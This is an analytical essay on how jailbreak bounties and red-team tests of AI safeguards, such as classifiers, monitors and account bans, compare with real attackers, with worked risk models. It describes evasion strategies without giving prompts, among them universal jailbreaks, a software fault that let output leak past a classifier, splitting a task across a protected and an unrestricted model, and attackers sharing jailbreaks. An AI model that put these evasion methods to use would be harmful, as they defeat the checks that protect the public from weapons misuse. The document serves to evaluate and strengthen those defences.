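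Nobody found a universal jailbreak. No participant's report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. When the researchers required a level of detail similar to the unrestricted model's, the best participant answered six of the ten. Someone who needed only one or two answers might still have been satisfied, and the finding that nobody had a universal jailbreak does not cover that case.

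Anthropic scored the answers participants obtained, regardless of how many blocked messages they had sent. A participant who succeeded after three thousand blocked messages would have earned the same score as one who succeeded after three. The scores therefore describe only the message-level defences.

One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues found that a fault in the surrounding software had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or pieces of words, after the output classifier had flagged the answer as harmful. They did not count this result as a failure of the classifiers, which makes sense in a study of classifiers, and they took the fault as a reason to test that software as well. But a real attacker could exploit a fault in either part, so if a live service had the same fault, an estimate of the attacker's chances would have to include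 it.

Human testers also spent those thousands of hours on one particular version, a strict prototype that refused far more requests than later versions did. The researchers then built improved classifiers, this time aimed at chemical weapons, and tested them with automated attacks. The new system refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The small increase in refusals was therefore measured on different classifiers from the ones that withstood thousands of hours of human attack.

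### A week in public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let a larger group of researchers test a demonstration version of its classifier system. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes eight levels, each with a question about the same kinds of weapons. The first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks would earn $10,000, and the first to pass them all with a single universal jailbreak would earn $20,000.

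HackerOne reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system in this test, and that four teams got past its defences at all eight levels. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a method that HackerOne calls borderline-universal, and two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid out $55,000.

During the week of testing, all four teams got the eight answers, but only one success involved a universal jailbreak.

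The demonstration's participants did in a week what the bounty's 183 participants could not do in two months, but the two results are not directly comparable. The bounty had ten questions and an unusually strict prototype, while the demonstration had eight questions and more participants. Public contests also attract people who enjoy them.

The number of chats is more informative about bans. Participants averaged about 885 each in roughly a week, all on a site whose purpose was to get answers about weapons. An ordinary customer account that sent anything like that would very likely attract a review. The total doesn't show whether the winning teams used far more or far fewer chats than average. If the first team to succeed needed 2,000, account enforcement would have had many opportunities to stop a real attacker doing the same, but few if the team needed only 40.

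Anthropic later announced another bounty, run through HackerOne, in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It again asked testers to find universal jailbreaks, this time against an updated version of its classifiers that was not yet in public use. Testing before release gives a developer time to fix what testers find, but it can't show how soon enforcement would catch a misbehaving customer, because the system has no customers yet.

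Later classifiers also had other testers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, for red-teaming "various versions" of their system. Readers therefore have to match each result to the version tested, as with the prototypes that OpenAI kept changing for UK AISI.

### From ASL-3 to Fable 5

In May 2025, Anthropic moved its classifiers from experiments to a major public model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the stricter protections, known as ASL-3, that the company first applied to that model. They are meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal.

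Anthropic's plan for meeting the standard includes two measures that limit how far its bounty results apply. First, Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline, after the conversation, to find jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks that the real-time classifiers may have missed. A bounty that scores only the answers would therefore record a success even if Anthropic could detect the attacker afterwards. Second, Anthropic exempts some users from the real-time restrictions after checking their organisation, their security and their compliance with its policies. A jailbreak test of the public service does not show what could happen if one of these users were malicious or if somebody stole their login.

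Anthropic's newest models are divided in the same way. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing approved work in those fields can apply for Mythos, the less restricted configuration.

Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards of the June 2026 version of Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The total combines groups that probably had different access, and its significance depends on how the work was divided. Thirty teams working for 100 hours each may bring more ideas than one team working for 3,000 hours, but they will spend much of their time discovering the same dead ends, whereas a single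 team can build on everything it learns.

Even so, the US government imposed export controls because of a jailbreak of Fable 5. On 1 July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier was blocking the technique "in over 99% of cases". A jailbreak can be dangerous without being universal, so Anthropic's earlier statement may still be true, but the absence of a universal jailbreak may provide little reassurance on its own. How much protection a 99% block rate gives also depends on what happens to an account after a block. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, an attacker who could make 100 attempts would expect one to succeed, while an attacker who lost the account after five would probably get nothing.

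When a request to Fable 5 is flagged, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic reports in the Fable 5 system card that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity evaluations. If a tester obtains a working exploit, the report needs to show which model wrote it, because an exploit from Opus 4.8 may be harmful but does not show that anyone got past the safeguards to the stronger model.

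Developers also disagree about what counts as a serious jailbreak, and Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe severity. It has published its own framework and asked governments, companies and researchers to comment. Until there is a shared standard, Anthropic's "no universal jailbreak" and OpenAI's "no qualifying jailbreak" are hard to compare, even if the two companies tested under identical conditions.

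### The conditions compared

The table lists the main tests. "Not stated" means that OpenAI leaves the item out of its description of that test.

| Test | Known conditions | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Bans off; rate limits not stated; testers saw prototypes, internal policies and monitors' reasoning | May to August 2025; hours not stated | More than a dozen vulnerability reports, with universal jailbreaks among the findings |
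| Four private firms on GPT-6 Astra | Ban status and rate limits not stated; feedback from each blocking stage | Hours not stated | No jailbreak met the severity criteria |
| OpenAI's own team on GPT-6 Astra | Testers saw the model's reasoning and internal policies | About 200,000 chip-hours in one part of the work | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then mitigated |
| Anthropic's classifier bounty | Invited participants; strict prototype; ten questions | 183 active people; about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak; at most six full answers |
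| Anthropic's public demonstration | Demonstration version; eight questions | 339 people; over 300,000 chats in about a week | Four teams passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Testing of Fable 5 before launch | Government, private and internal testers | Thousands of hours in total | No universal jailbreak |

In some respects these reports disclose more than a penetration-test report would. A company that commissions a penetration test usually keeps the findings private, while anyone can read that Anthropic's bounty participants got six answers out of ten, or that a software fault produced an apparent universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues also give a confidence interval for the hours worked, and Anthropic gives the number of active participants in a separate summary. OpenAI lists what it gave UK AISI as frankly as a bank's threat-led test records leg-ups, and acknowledges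 that real attackers would lack those advantages.

The reports disclose less about how the defences reacted during the test. Under the payment-card guidance, penetration testers should report any restrictions on hours or bandwidth and any time a protection system blocked them. OpenAI says only that the number of UK AISI's flags was large, and gives no rate limits for either UK AISI or the four private firms. It also does not say when the testers received help, a detail that red teams at European banks have to include in their test plans. OpenAI lists access to the monitors' reasoning as one of UK AISI's advantages, but does not say which of the dozen or more vulnerabilities the testers found by reading it.

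## Why exempt testers at all, and which way does it bias the result?

A provider that exempts a red team from bans knowingly makes the test less realistic. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons for doing it anyway. Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and their results become more volatile.

If a tester loses one account a day and needs three hours to replace it, they spend fifteen hours of a forty-hour week on sign-ups instead of the jailbreaking the provider hired them to do.

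The volatility comes mostly from the small number of expected successes. Suppose that one attempt in 300 works on average, attempts are independent, and ten testers have one account each. If the accounts are exempt and each tester makes 300 attempts, the team can expect about ten successes. If the provider closes each account after 20 attempts, the team makes only 200 attempts and has roughly an even chance of finding nothing, so two equally skilled teams could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards.

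Bans also keep testers from finding flaws, much as an active firewall does in a penetration test. Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards independently as well as together, because a strong safeguard may hide a weakness in another. If the provider closes the testers' account after ten flags, they may never find a weak output classifier that the next few messages would have exposed. An attacker who draws fewer flags could still exploit it.

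### What the exemption leaves out

The main objection to exempting testers is that the test then does not measure enforcement, which the provider may be relying on. Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear possible today, and that people will probably find universal jailbreaks. For Fable 5, it therefore aimed to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly, and to make universal jailbreaks very hard to produce. It keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, even though this hurts its relations with customers.

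An exempt test can measure the first part of this strategy, how much effort it takes to produce a jailbreak, but not how soon Anthropic would stop somebody using one. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, finds this gap in today's evaluations, which largely focus on model-level safeguards and do not cover access controls or monitoring after release.

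The exemption also makes testers less discreet than an attacker with one good account would probably be. They may try the crudest version of a request first or leave an automated attack running overnight.

This makes the provider's log of would-be bans harder to use. Suppose the log shows that an exempt tester would have lost twelve accounts before finding a jailbreak. A cautious attacker might have found the same jailbreak after losing only two, so a correction that assumed twelve bans would exaggerate how much bans protect the service. But caution takes time, and the attacker might need several more weeks.

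Testers will be more careful if they are penalized for carelessness. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer tell testers when they would have lost an account and count it against their score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to five biology questions from a clean chat "without prompting moderation". A jailbreak that worked but set off the monitors would not have won the full prize. But that condition applies to the finished prompt, and the published rules mention no penalty for flags while testers are searching for one, when an ordinary user would be most likely to lose an account.

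### Stronger or weaker than an attacker?

Even with bans left aside, a red team differs from an attacker in several ways, some of which make it stronger and some weaker.

Inside information and feedback from each stage of the safeguards give testers an advantage over attackers, who have to guess. Testers may also learn whether the answers they obtain are correct. In a hypothetical example from Clymer and colleagues, testers receive a correctness score for each submission, whereas a novice with faulty instructions for a weapon may not discover the fault until the weapon fails.

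A red team can also use a jailbreak faster than most attackers could. Once testers have a universal jailbreak, they can go through a list of harmful requests in an afternoon. A real attacker's project may need only a few answers a day, which gives the provider time to notice the jailbreak and block it. Clymer and colleagues correct for this by having the developer update its safeguards after every three requests a tester fulfils, or every 24 hours if that comes sooner.

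Testers are at a disadvantage because their contracts may last only a few weeks and a released model faces far more people than any red team can hire. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release, with individual testers able to spend months searching for attacks. Testers also have to obey the law, which rules out some ways of getting replacement accounts, so the developer has to rely on experts to judge how much those methods would help attackers.

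Attackers can share what they know. AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that the militant group Boko Haram is reportedly training its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. A recruit who is taught a working technique doesn't have to search for one. The necessary knowledge may also be easy to find. Research by one of the pair found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

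Some of the best people may also stay out of official tests. OpenAI (2026) now runs its biology bounty as a continuous private programme and has doubled the top reward to $50,000, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who was interested in the earlier bounty but thought signing such an agreement "in this area is a lot to ask". Those who take part may not try their hardest. Clymer and colleagues warn that employees or shareholders of the developer may not want to delay a launch, and that testers can get bored.

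| Condition of the test | Tester compared with an attacker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No bans | Stronger | Can continue a search that would cost an attacker several accounts |
| Inside information | Stronger | Knows what the safeguards are looking for |
| Feedback from each stage | Stronger | Can see which safeguard to work on |
| Short engagement | Weaker | Has to stop when the contract ends |
| Legal limits | Weaker | Cannot use stolen identities or bought accounts |
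| Small team | Weaker | Tries fewer ideas than the public will |
| No shared jailbreaks | Weaker | Has to find what an attacker might copy |
| Harmless stand-in tasks | Could be either | The stand-in may be easier or harder than the real task |

Wang and colleagues advise readers to allow for a larger gap between test and reality when testers use a stand-in for a task that is too dangerous to test directly. They add that a model may recognise an exaggerated scenario as an exercise and "play along", which would make it look easier to misuse than it is.

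One difference can outweigh all the others, so counting the rows won't show which way a particular result is biased. Suppose an exempt team finds a jailbreak in 100 hours. Without inside feedback it would have needed 250 hours, and replacing banned accounts would have added another 50. An attacker who starts from scratch would therefore need 300 hours, so the test overstates the risk from that person. Someone who copies the jailbreak from a forum may need one hour, a hundredth of the team's time, so the test understates the risk from that person.

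An exempt test therefore gives an upper bound on risk only for attackers whom the testers match or exceed in skill, time and resources. Clymer and colleagues try to meet this condition by giving their testers a cash budget and access to black markets, social media, crowd-workers and other AI models. But the attacker they consider is a novice with less than $30,000, so the bound would not apply to an organised criminal group with much more money and expertise.

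If an exempt team with inside feedback finds nothing, its advantages make the failure more reassuring. The main worry is then what the team lacked, such as time or a shared jailbreak. If the team succeeds, the provider needs to know how much the exemption and feedback contributed.

### Researchers who do lose their accounts

Some researchers outside the companies test live services from ordinary accounts, often without permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image-generation company, did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system plagiarised images. The suspensions came without refunds and soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blocks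 on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts.

These researchers face the real defences, but their results understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. If a provider closes a researcher's account after 40 failed attempts, the researcher knows only that a jailbreak would have taken more than 40. The result is right-censored, like that of a penetration test that ends without a break-in. An attacker with ten accounts could make 400 attempts, and the study provides no evidence about the last 360.

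Many researchers stop testing well before they have to, because they need the same accounts for the rest of their work. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers chose milder attacks for fear of the consequences, and favoured downloadable models such as Meta's Llama 2 partly to avoid bans. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did this research, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the risk deterred completely. A criminal has less to lose from a ban, so the published attempts may be tamer than the ones a provider faces.

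If a study ends in a ban and the researcher records how many messages and days it took, readers learn something about how the provider enforces its rules that an exempt test cannot show. But a researcher who makes no effort to hide will probably be banned sooner than a careful attacker would, and a handful of bans is not enough to estimate the typical time before one.

### Safe harbours since 2024

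In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies protect this kind of research with two safe harbours, or promises not to penalise people who follow agreed rules. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who tested its systems in good faith and followed its policy for disclosing flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts. The group's blog summary, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, also lists rate limits among the technical obstacles.

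Exempting researchers is difficult because an attacker can claim to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities and nonprofits vet applicants in advance, with each organisation responsible for any misuse traced to its API keys. Alternatively, a company could suspend accounts as usual and offer a transparent appeal. This would be fairer to researchers than no recourse, but the suspension would still interrupt the test, so only advance vetting would produce something close to an exempt account.

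After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues considered the scope somewhat ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. In a later policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) still found that few companies provided concrete protections for good-faith research.

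Since then, companies have done more to accept reports of jailbreaks than to protect the accounts of people looking for them. HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research, under which organisations promise to take no legal action against researchers and to grant them "limited exemptions" from restrictive terms of service. These exemptions might cover account bans, but the announcement does not guarantee this, and it names no AI developer that has adopted the standard.

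According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026. To report chemical and biological weapons jailbreaks, researchers had to join a bounty and sign a non-disclosure agreement at both companies. Anthropic had also opened an unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone could use without signing one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

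Being able to report a jailbreak does not mean that researchers are allowed to search for one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that existing safe harbours may not clearly apply. Anthropic, for example, excludes red-teaming of its models from its general vulnerability disclosure policy.

Some services let testers get permission in advance. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many companies, sets out its rules in *Red Teaming*. Customers who test without approval risk bans from a model's provider or from the whole platform. Approval generally takes five business days and lets OpenRouter coordinate with the providers so that they do not flag the account for policy violations. This works much like a technical safe harbour, but if nobody records flags as a result, the tester cannot work out when an ordinary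 user would have been banned.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* offers approved users access with "adjusted safeguards", but this is no substitute for exempting testers, because a jailbreak found from such an account may not work on the public service.

### Testing the system or its parts

Wang and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI argued in 2025 that red-teaming research should move from models to whole systems. They distinguish the model, the product built on it, and the system, which also includes the monitoring, the engineering staff and the users. Because much misuse takes many turns, they argue, a provider often has time to repair its safeguards as well as ban the user. Testing only the model leaves out the rest of the system, including these responses.

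They want red teams to attack the monitoring too, by trying to complete a harmful task undetected. They also call for research into sybil detection (recognising that one person is behind many accounts) and into better ways of proving identity.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty pays outsiders who find ways to evade account restrictions, suspensions and bans (OpenAI, 2026). The program excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI tests for in private campaigns. One person could therefore show that bans are easy to evade and another that a jailbreak works, without anyone showing how far an attacker could get by combining the two.

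Separate results don't show how much the safeguards overlap. Suppose a model's refusals stop 90 of 100 attacks, and a classifier tested alone also stops 90. If the classifier catches nine of the ten attacks that the model misses, only one gets through. If both miss the same ten, all ten get through and the classifier has added nothing.

Bans are especially likely to overlap with other safeguards because they depend on flags from classifiers and monitors. A jailbreak that none of these detect produces no flags, so the provider has no reason to close the account. Multiplying the success rate from an exempt test by an average chance of escaping a ban would therefore understate the danger of this attack, and could overstate the danger of one that triggers flags at every step.

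There are still good reasons to test a system's parts separately. UK AISI notes that evaluating every safeguard at once is often impractical. Whole-system tests can also be hard to interpret. Longpre and colleagues found that testers of closed services may not know whether a filter caught the message, the model declined it or the interface cut off the answer. Developers need to know which safeguard failed to repair it. Wang and colleagues accept this, so their proposal includes independent tests of the parts.

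Some organizations have also looked at how to combine the separate results. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes early work on estimating the remaining risk from individual controls and how well they work together. GovAI suggests combining results from all the safeguards into overall "safeguard levels". It also recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, since safeguards may differ between platforms.

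For finding flaws, the case for exempt accounts and separate tests is stronger. But Wang and colleagues are right that estimating a real attacker's chances requires somebody to test the whole system, including bans. That test can be much smaller than the search for jailbreaks. Even five testers using ordinary accounts, without the knowledge of the staff who review flags, could show whether the bans expected from the logs happen, and whether they take hours or weeks.

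## How can bans be added back as time lost to the attacker?

A log of would-be bans shows when an ordinary user would have lost an account, but not how long the user would have needed to get around the ban. A week's delay may end an attacker's project, while ten minutes is only a nuisance. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring this lost time and adding it to the time needed by testers who were exempt from bans. The sum is the attacker's evasion time, which is the time spent getting past safeguards, excluding the time needed for the task itself. They then estimate how many attackers would give up because of the delay.

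The method is for a hypothetical developer that wants to show that its AI assistant adds no more than a tolerable amount of expected harm. The attackers are novices who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

### Testing the safeguards and the bans separately

The developer asks experts on the threat to write a set of harmful requests covering the stages of an attacker's project. In the main evaluation, testers try to get these requests answered with every safeguard active except account banning. They may rephrase a request, split it up, or combine parts of several answers. The developer scores each result from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the answer from a model without safeguards. The scores produce a curve for each tester that shows the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards.

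Each time a tester would have been banned, the developer notifies them, as described earlier, and adds time to their recorded hours. If each ban adds two hours, a tester who works for 40 hours and would have been banned ten times has a recorded time of 60 hours.

The time added for a ban comes from a second test, the ban evaluation, in which a separate red team tries to get past the identity checks and back onto the service. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't try. The developer needs to run this test only once for a given set of identity checks, and may be able to take the figure from existing studies instead.

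Adding time for each ban also gives testers a reason to be careful. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, so each ban puts the bonus at risk by adding to a tester's hours. Suppose a tester can find a jailbreak by brute force in 20 hours, with 30 would-be bans, or by careful work in 60 hours, with three. If each ban adds six hours, the totals are 200 hours for brute force and 78 for careful work. If each ban adds half an hour, the totals are 35 and 61.5 hours, and brute force is better.

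A real attacker would face the same choice, so the developer should run the ban evaluation first and tell testers before they start how much time each ban will add. Adding that time to a finished log would bring back the exaggeration caused by careless testers.

### From hours to expected damage

Clymer and colleagues call the rest of the method an uplift model because it estimates how much risk the assistant adds. The model needs several inputs.

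| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts |
| f(t) | Willingness to pay: how the time that attackers will spend is distributed | Experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
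| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per day when nothing blocks them | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| E(r) | Total evasion time for r requests, including the charge for bans | Main and ban evaluations |

"Willingness to pay" refers here to time, not money. The functions p_none and p_pre are time-cost curves, which give the chance of success for each amount of time invested. The developer has to work out a third curve, p_post, for the assistant with its safeguards on:

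p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who sends Q requests per day needs r/Q days to make r requests to an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the attacker needs r/Q days plus the time spent evading the safeguards to make the same r requests, and then has the same chance of success. The safeguards reduce risk only because some attackers give up before making all r requests.

The expected damage per year with safeguards is:

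R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

For each length of time an attacker might persist, the integral multiplies the chance of success by the share of attackers who persist for that long, and adds up the results. The risk with no assistant, R_none, has the same form with p_none in place of p_post. (The paper prints p_pre in that formula, but this contradicts its own definitions and would make the risk with no assistant equal to the risk from an unprotected assistant.) The uplift is R_post minus R_none.

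### A twenty-day project

In an invented example, an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the project takes 20 eight-hour days with an unprotected assistant. In the main evaluation, getting past the safeguards takes another five days and would have led to 30 bans. If replacing an account takes six hours, the bans add 180 hours, or 22.5 days, for a total of 47.5 days. If it takes 30 minutes, they add 15 hours, for a total of 26.9 days.

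Suppose that attackers' persistence follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. The share still working after t days is then e^(−t/30).

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who last long enough |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 51% |
| Safeguards without bans | 25 | 43% |
| Bans, 30 minutes per replacement | 26.9 | 41% |
| Bans, six hours per replacement | 47.5 | 21% |

The bans more than halve the share of attackers who finish when accounts are slow to replace, but make almost no difference when replacement is fast, even though the provider closes just as many accounts. In practice, the number of bans would probably rise above 30 with fast replacement, because attackers would have less reason to be careful.

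To turn these shares into damage, suppose that an attacker with all 100 answers succeeds one time in ten, and that one with fewer never does. If 20 people a year make an attempt and each success causes $50 million in damage, the expected damage would be $100 million a year if everyone finished, so each percentage point in the table represents $1 million a year. Suppose also that the project would take 120 days without an AI assistant, in which case about 2% of attackers would finish. An unprotected assistant then adds $49.5 million a year in expected damage. With safeguards, it adds $39.0 million if replacement is fast and $18.7 million if it is slow. A developer that accepts at most $25 million a year in added damage could release the assistant only if replacement was slow.

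These results depend heavily on how long attackers persist. In the slow case, the safeguards add 27.5 days in total. If attackers persist for ten days on average, this delay stops 94% of those who would otherwise have finished, but if the average is 100 days, it stops only 24%. The shape of the distribution of persistence times also matters. If every attacker gave up after exactly 30 days, slow replacement would stop all of them and fast replacement would stop none.

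Evasion time also varies between attackers, and using only the average would understate the risk. Suppose half of them find a jailbreak immediately and the other half lose 55 days. The average delay is 27.5 days, but about 30% finish, compared with 21% if everyone lost 27.5 days, because half of the attackers lose no time. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by treating E(r) as a random variable built from all the testers' curves.

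### Evasion times from a real test

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains some of the data needed to estimate E(r). Four attempts in Anthropic's public demonstration succeeded in getting all eight questions answered. Anthropic estimates that each took at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Going from seven answers to eight took at least three more hours of active work.

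E(8) was therefore about 50 hours for these four people, or just over six working days, before adding any time lost to bans. The attacker in the invented example needs 100 answers, which take E(100). If a winner's jailbreak worked immediately on every further question, E(100) would also be about six days, and 42% of attackers would finish. If each of the other 92 answers took three more hours, E(100) would be about 41 days, and 13% would finish. In this example, the extrapolation from eight answers to 100 matters at least as much as the time it takes to replace an account.

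The 50-hour average is also too low for a typical participant because it leaves out the other 335 participants, who did not finish. A fair estimate would have to include their times, which are right-censored. An automated grader also gave participants feedback on the quality of their answers, and the successful ones needed at least 40 rounds of it for the sixth question alone.

Clymer and colleagues would let testers attempt the easiest requests first. Real attackers usually need answers in the order their project requires, so a hard third question could hold up someone who could easily have got answers to the next twenty. The testers' curve is therefore too favourable to attackers, but the developer can accept an error in that direction because it wants an upper bound on risk.

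### Patches and sudden jailbreaks

Vulnerability patching is also hard to measure in an ordinary red-team exercise. The hypothetical developer's daily updates draw on jailbreaks caught by its classifiers, posted online or reported by bounty hunters, so an attacker's method may stop working overnight. But if testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer sees few patches and can't tell how much patching slows attackers down.

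Clymer and colleagues suggest getting more information from each jailbreak that testers discover. The developer edits the jailbreak into several variations, gives each one to a different tester and treats the results as separate what-if cases. Ten testers with ten variations give a steadier estimate of what an attacker gains before the patch than the one person who found the original. However, the variations are not equivalent to ten independent discoveries, because one patch may stop them all.

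Anthropic measured how well a real patch works by dividing its red-team data by date, training a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks and testing it on the later ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though putting it into service could take days. Blocking of harmless material also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of biology questions.

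In the invented example, if each jailbreak lasts two days, the attacker gets ten answers from each and needs ten jailbreaks. If each takes 50 hours to find, the evasion time is 500 hours, or 62.5 days, and only 6% of attackers finish, even with no bans. Fast patching may therefore protect a service more than bans do, if the developer finds out about the jailbreaks.

A developer also has to plan for a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming available to everyone. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by starting attempts at random times and then, on a chosen day, making the safeguards ineffective against every attacker. Attackers who have already started keep their progress and work faster from then on. Someone halfway through the 47.5-day project would need ten more days instead of almost 24.

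With the paper's example inputs, the estimated risk crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer allows itself one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access, so it would respond in time.

But the three-month delay applies only to those inputs. In the twenty-day example, every attacker who was already at work and did not give up would have all 100 answers within 20 days of the jailbreak's release, so a month would be too slow. The paper's pseudo-code also appears to count an attacker's progress from before the jailbreak twice. If the program behind the three-month figure did the same, it overstated the risk after the jailbreak, and the correct delay would be longer.

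The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt. This could understate the risk, since a well-publicised jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise try. The simulation further assumes that a jailbroken assistant performs as well as an unprotected one. This fits the finding in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that the most advanced jailbreaks barely affect the most capable models. The assumption may have seemed pessimistic in 2025, when Anthropic found that many jailbreaks made answers worse.

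### What a ban costs besides time

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". One is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

An attacker who is banned can lose money as well as time. If a replacement account costs $50 and arrives in ten minutes, adding only ten minutes per ban ignores most of the loss. Thirty such accounts would cost $1,500, or 5% of the maximum budget for one of these novices. A developer could convert the account price into hours at an assumed wage, or state the whole result in money using actual account prices. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) already gives a dollar cost for finding a universal jailbreak.

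Even the time lost is not always easy to define. If an identity check takes three days to process but only ten minutes to fill in, an attacker can do other work in the meantime, or apply for several accounts before needing them. Adding three days would then be far too much. But an attacker who signed up under a real name might accept losing six hours but not the risk of a police report, and would stop after the first warning. For that person, any reasonable number of hours would be too low.

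An attacker might also respond to a ban by switching to another company's assistant. FAR.AI warns that terrorists and others could do this because safeguards vary so much between companies. If the other assistant is equally capable and easier to jailbreak, the ban reduces the risk from the first company's product but may barely reduce the total risk.

AI changes much more about cyberattacks than the time they take. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack. They separately estimated the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. AI affected all four, and none was the main cause of the added risk in every scenario. The uplift model uses the same number of attempts (a) and damage per success (D) with or without the assistant, so it would miss the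 added risk from an assistant that helped ransomware groups attack larger companies or drew new people into ransomware. A developer could use different values of a and D for each situation, but would need more estimates from its experts. Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities.

The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who asks a strong, protected model only the parts of a task that look innocent, and takes the openly harmful parts to a weaker model that refuses nothing. Such an attacker might get very few bans. The main evaluation can capture this strategy, since testers may split up requests and use other AI models, but only if they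 think of it and the developer gives them enough time.

### Attackers who share what they find

The uplift model treats each attempt as independent. If ten attackers each have a 20% chance of success, the expected number of successes is two, whether or not they depend on the same jailbreak. If the attempts are independent, the chance that nobody succeeds is about 11%. If all ten depend on one jailbreak that works for everyone or for nobody, the chance that nobody succeeds is 80%, and the chance that all ten succeed is 20%. A limit on expected damage treats the two cases as equal, although most governments would probably prefer independent attempts.

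Sharing also reduces the delay. Suppose one attacker does all the searching, loses 30 accounts and passes the finished jailbreak to nine others. If the jailbreak keeps working and draws no flags, each of the nine needs about 20 days instead of 47.5, and about half of them will last that long. Applying the red team's evasion time to all ten attackers would count ten searches when only one took place.

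The sudden-jailbreak simulation covers a method that everyone gets at once, but not one that a small group shares quietly. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a weapons-maker would buy a private universal jailbreak. The seller would have to find it well before the many other people looking for one, and every buyer would have to keep it secret despite a bounty of up to $26,000. The buyer would also risk detection during the purchase. These reasons are sensible, but Anthropic does not attach a probability to them, so they can't supply a value for the model.

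### Harm from a few requests

Bans, daily patches and a one-month response work only if the attacker's project lasts long enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for threats where a few requests can cause significant harm, and leave threats that develop quickly as an open problem.

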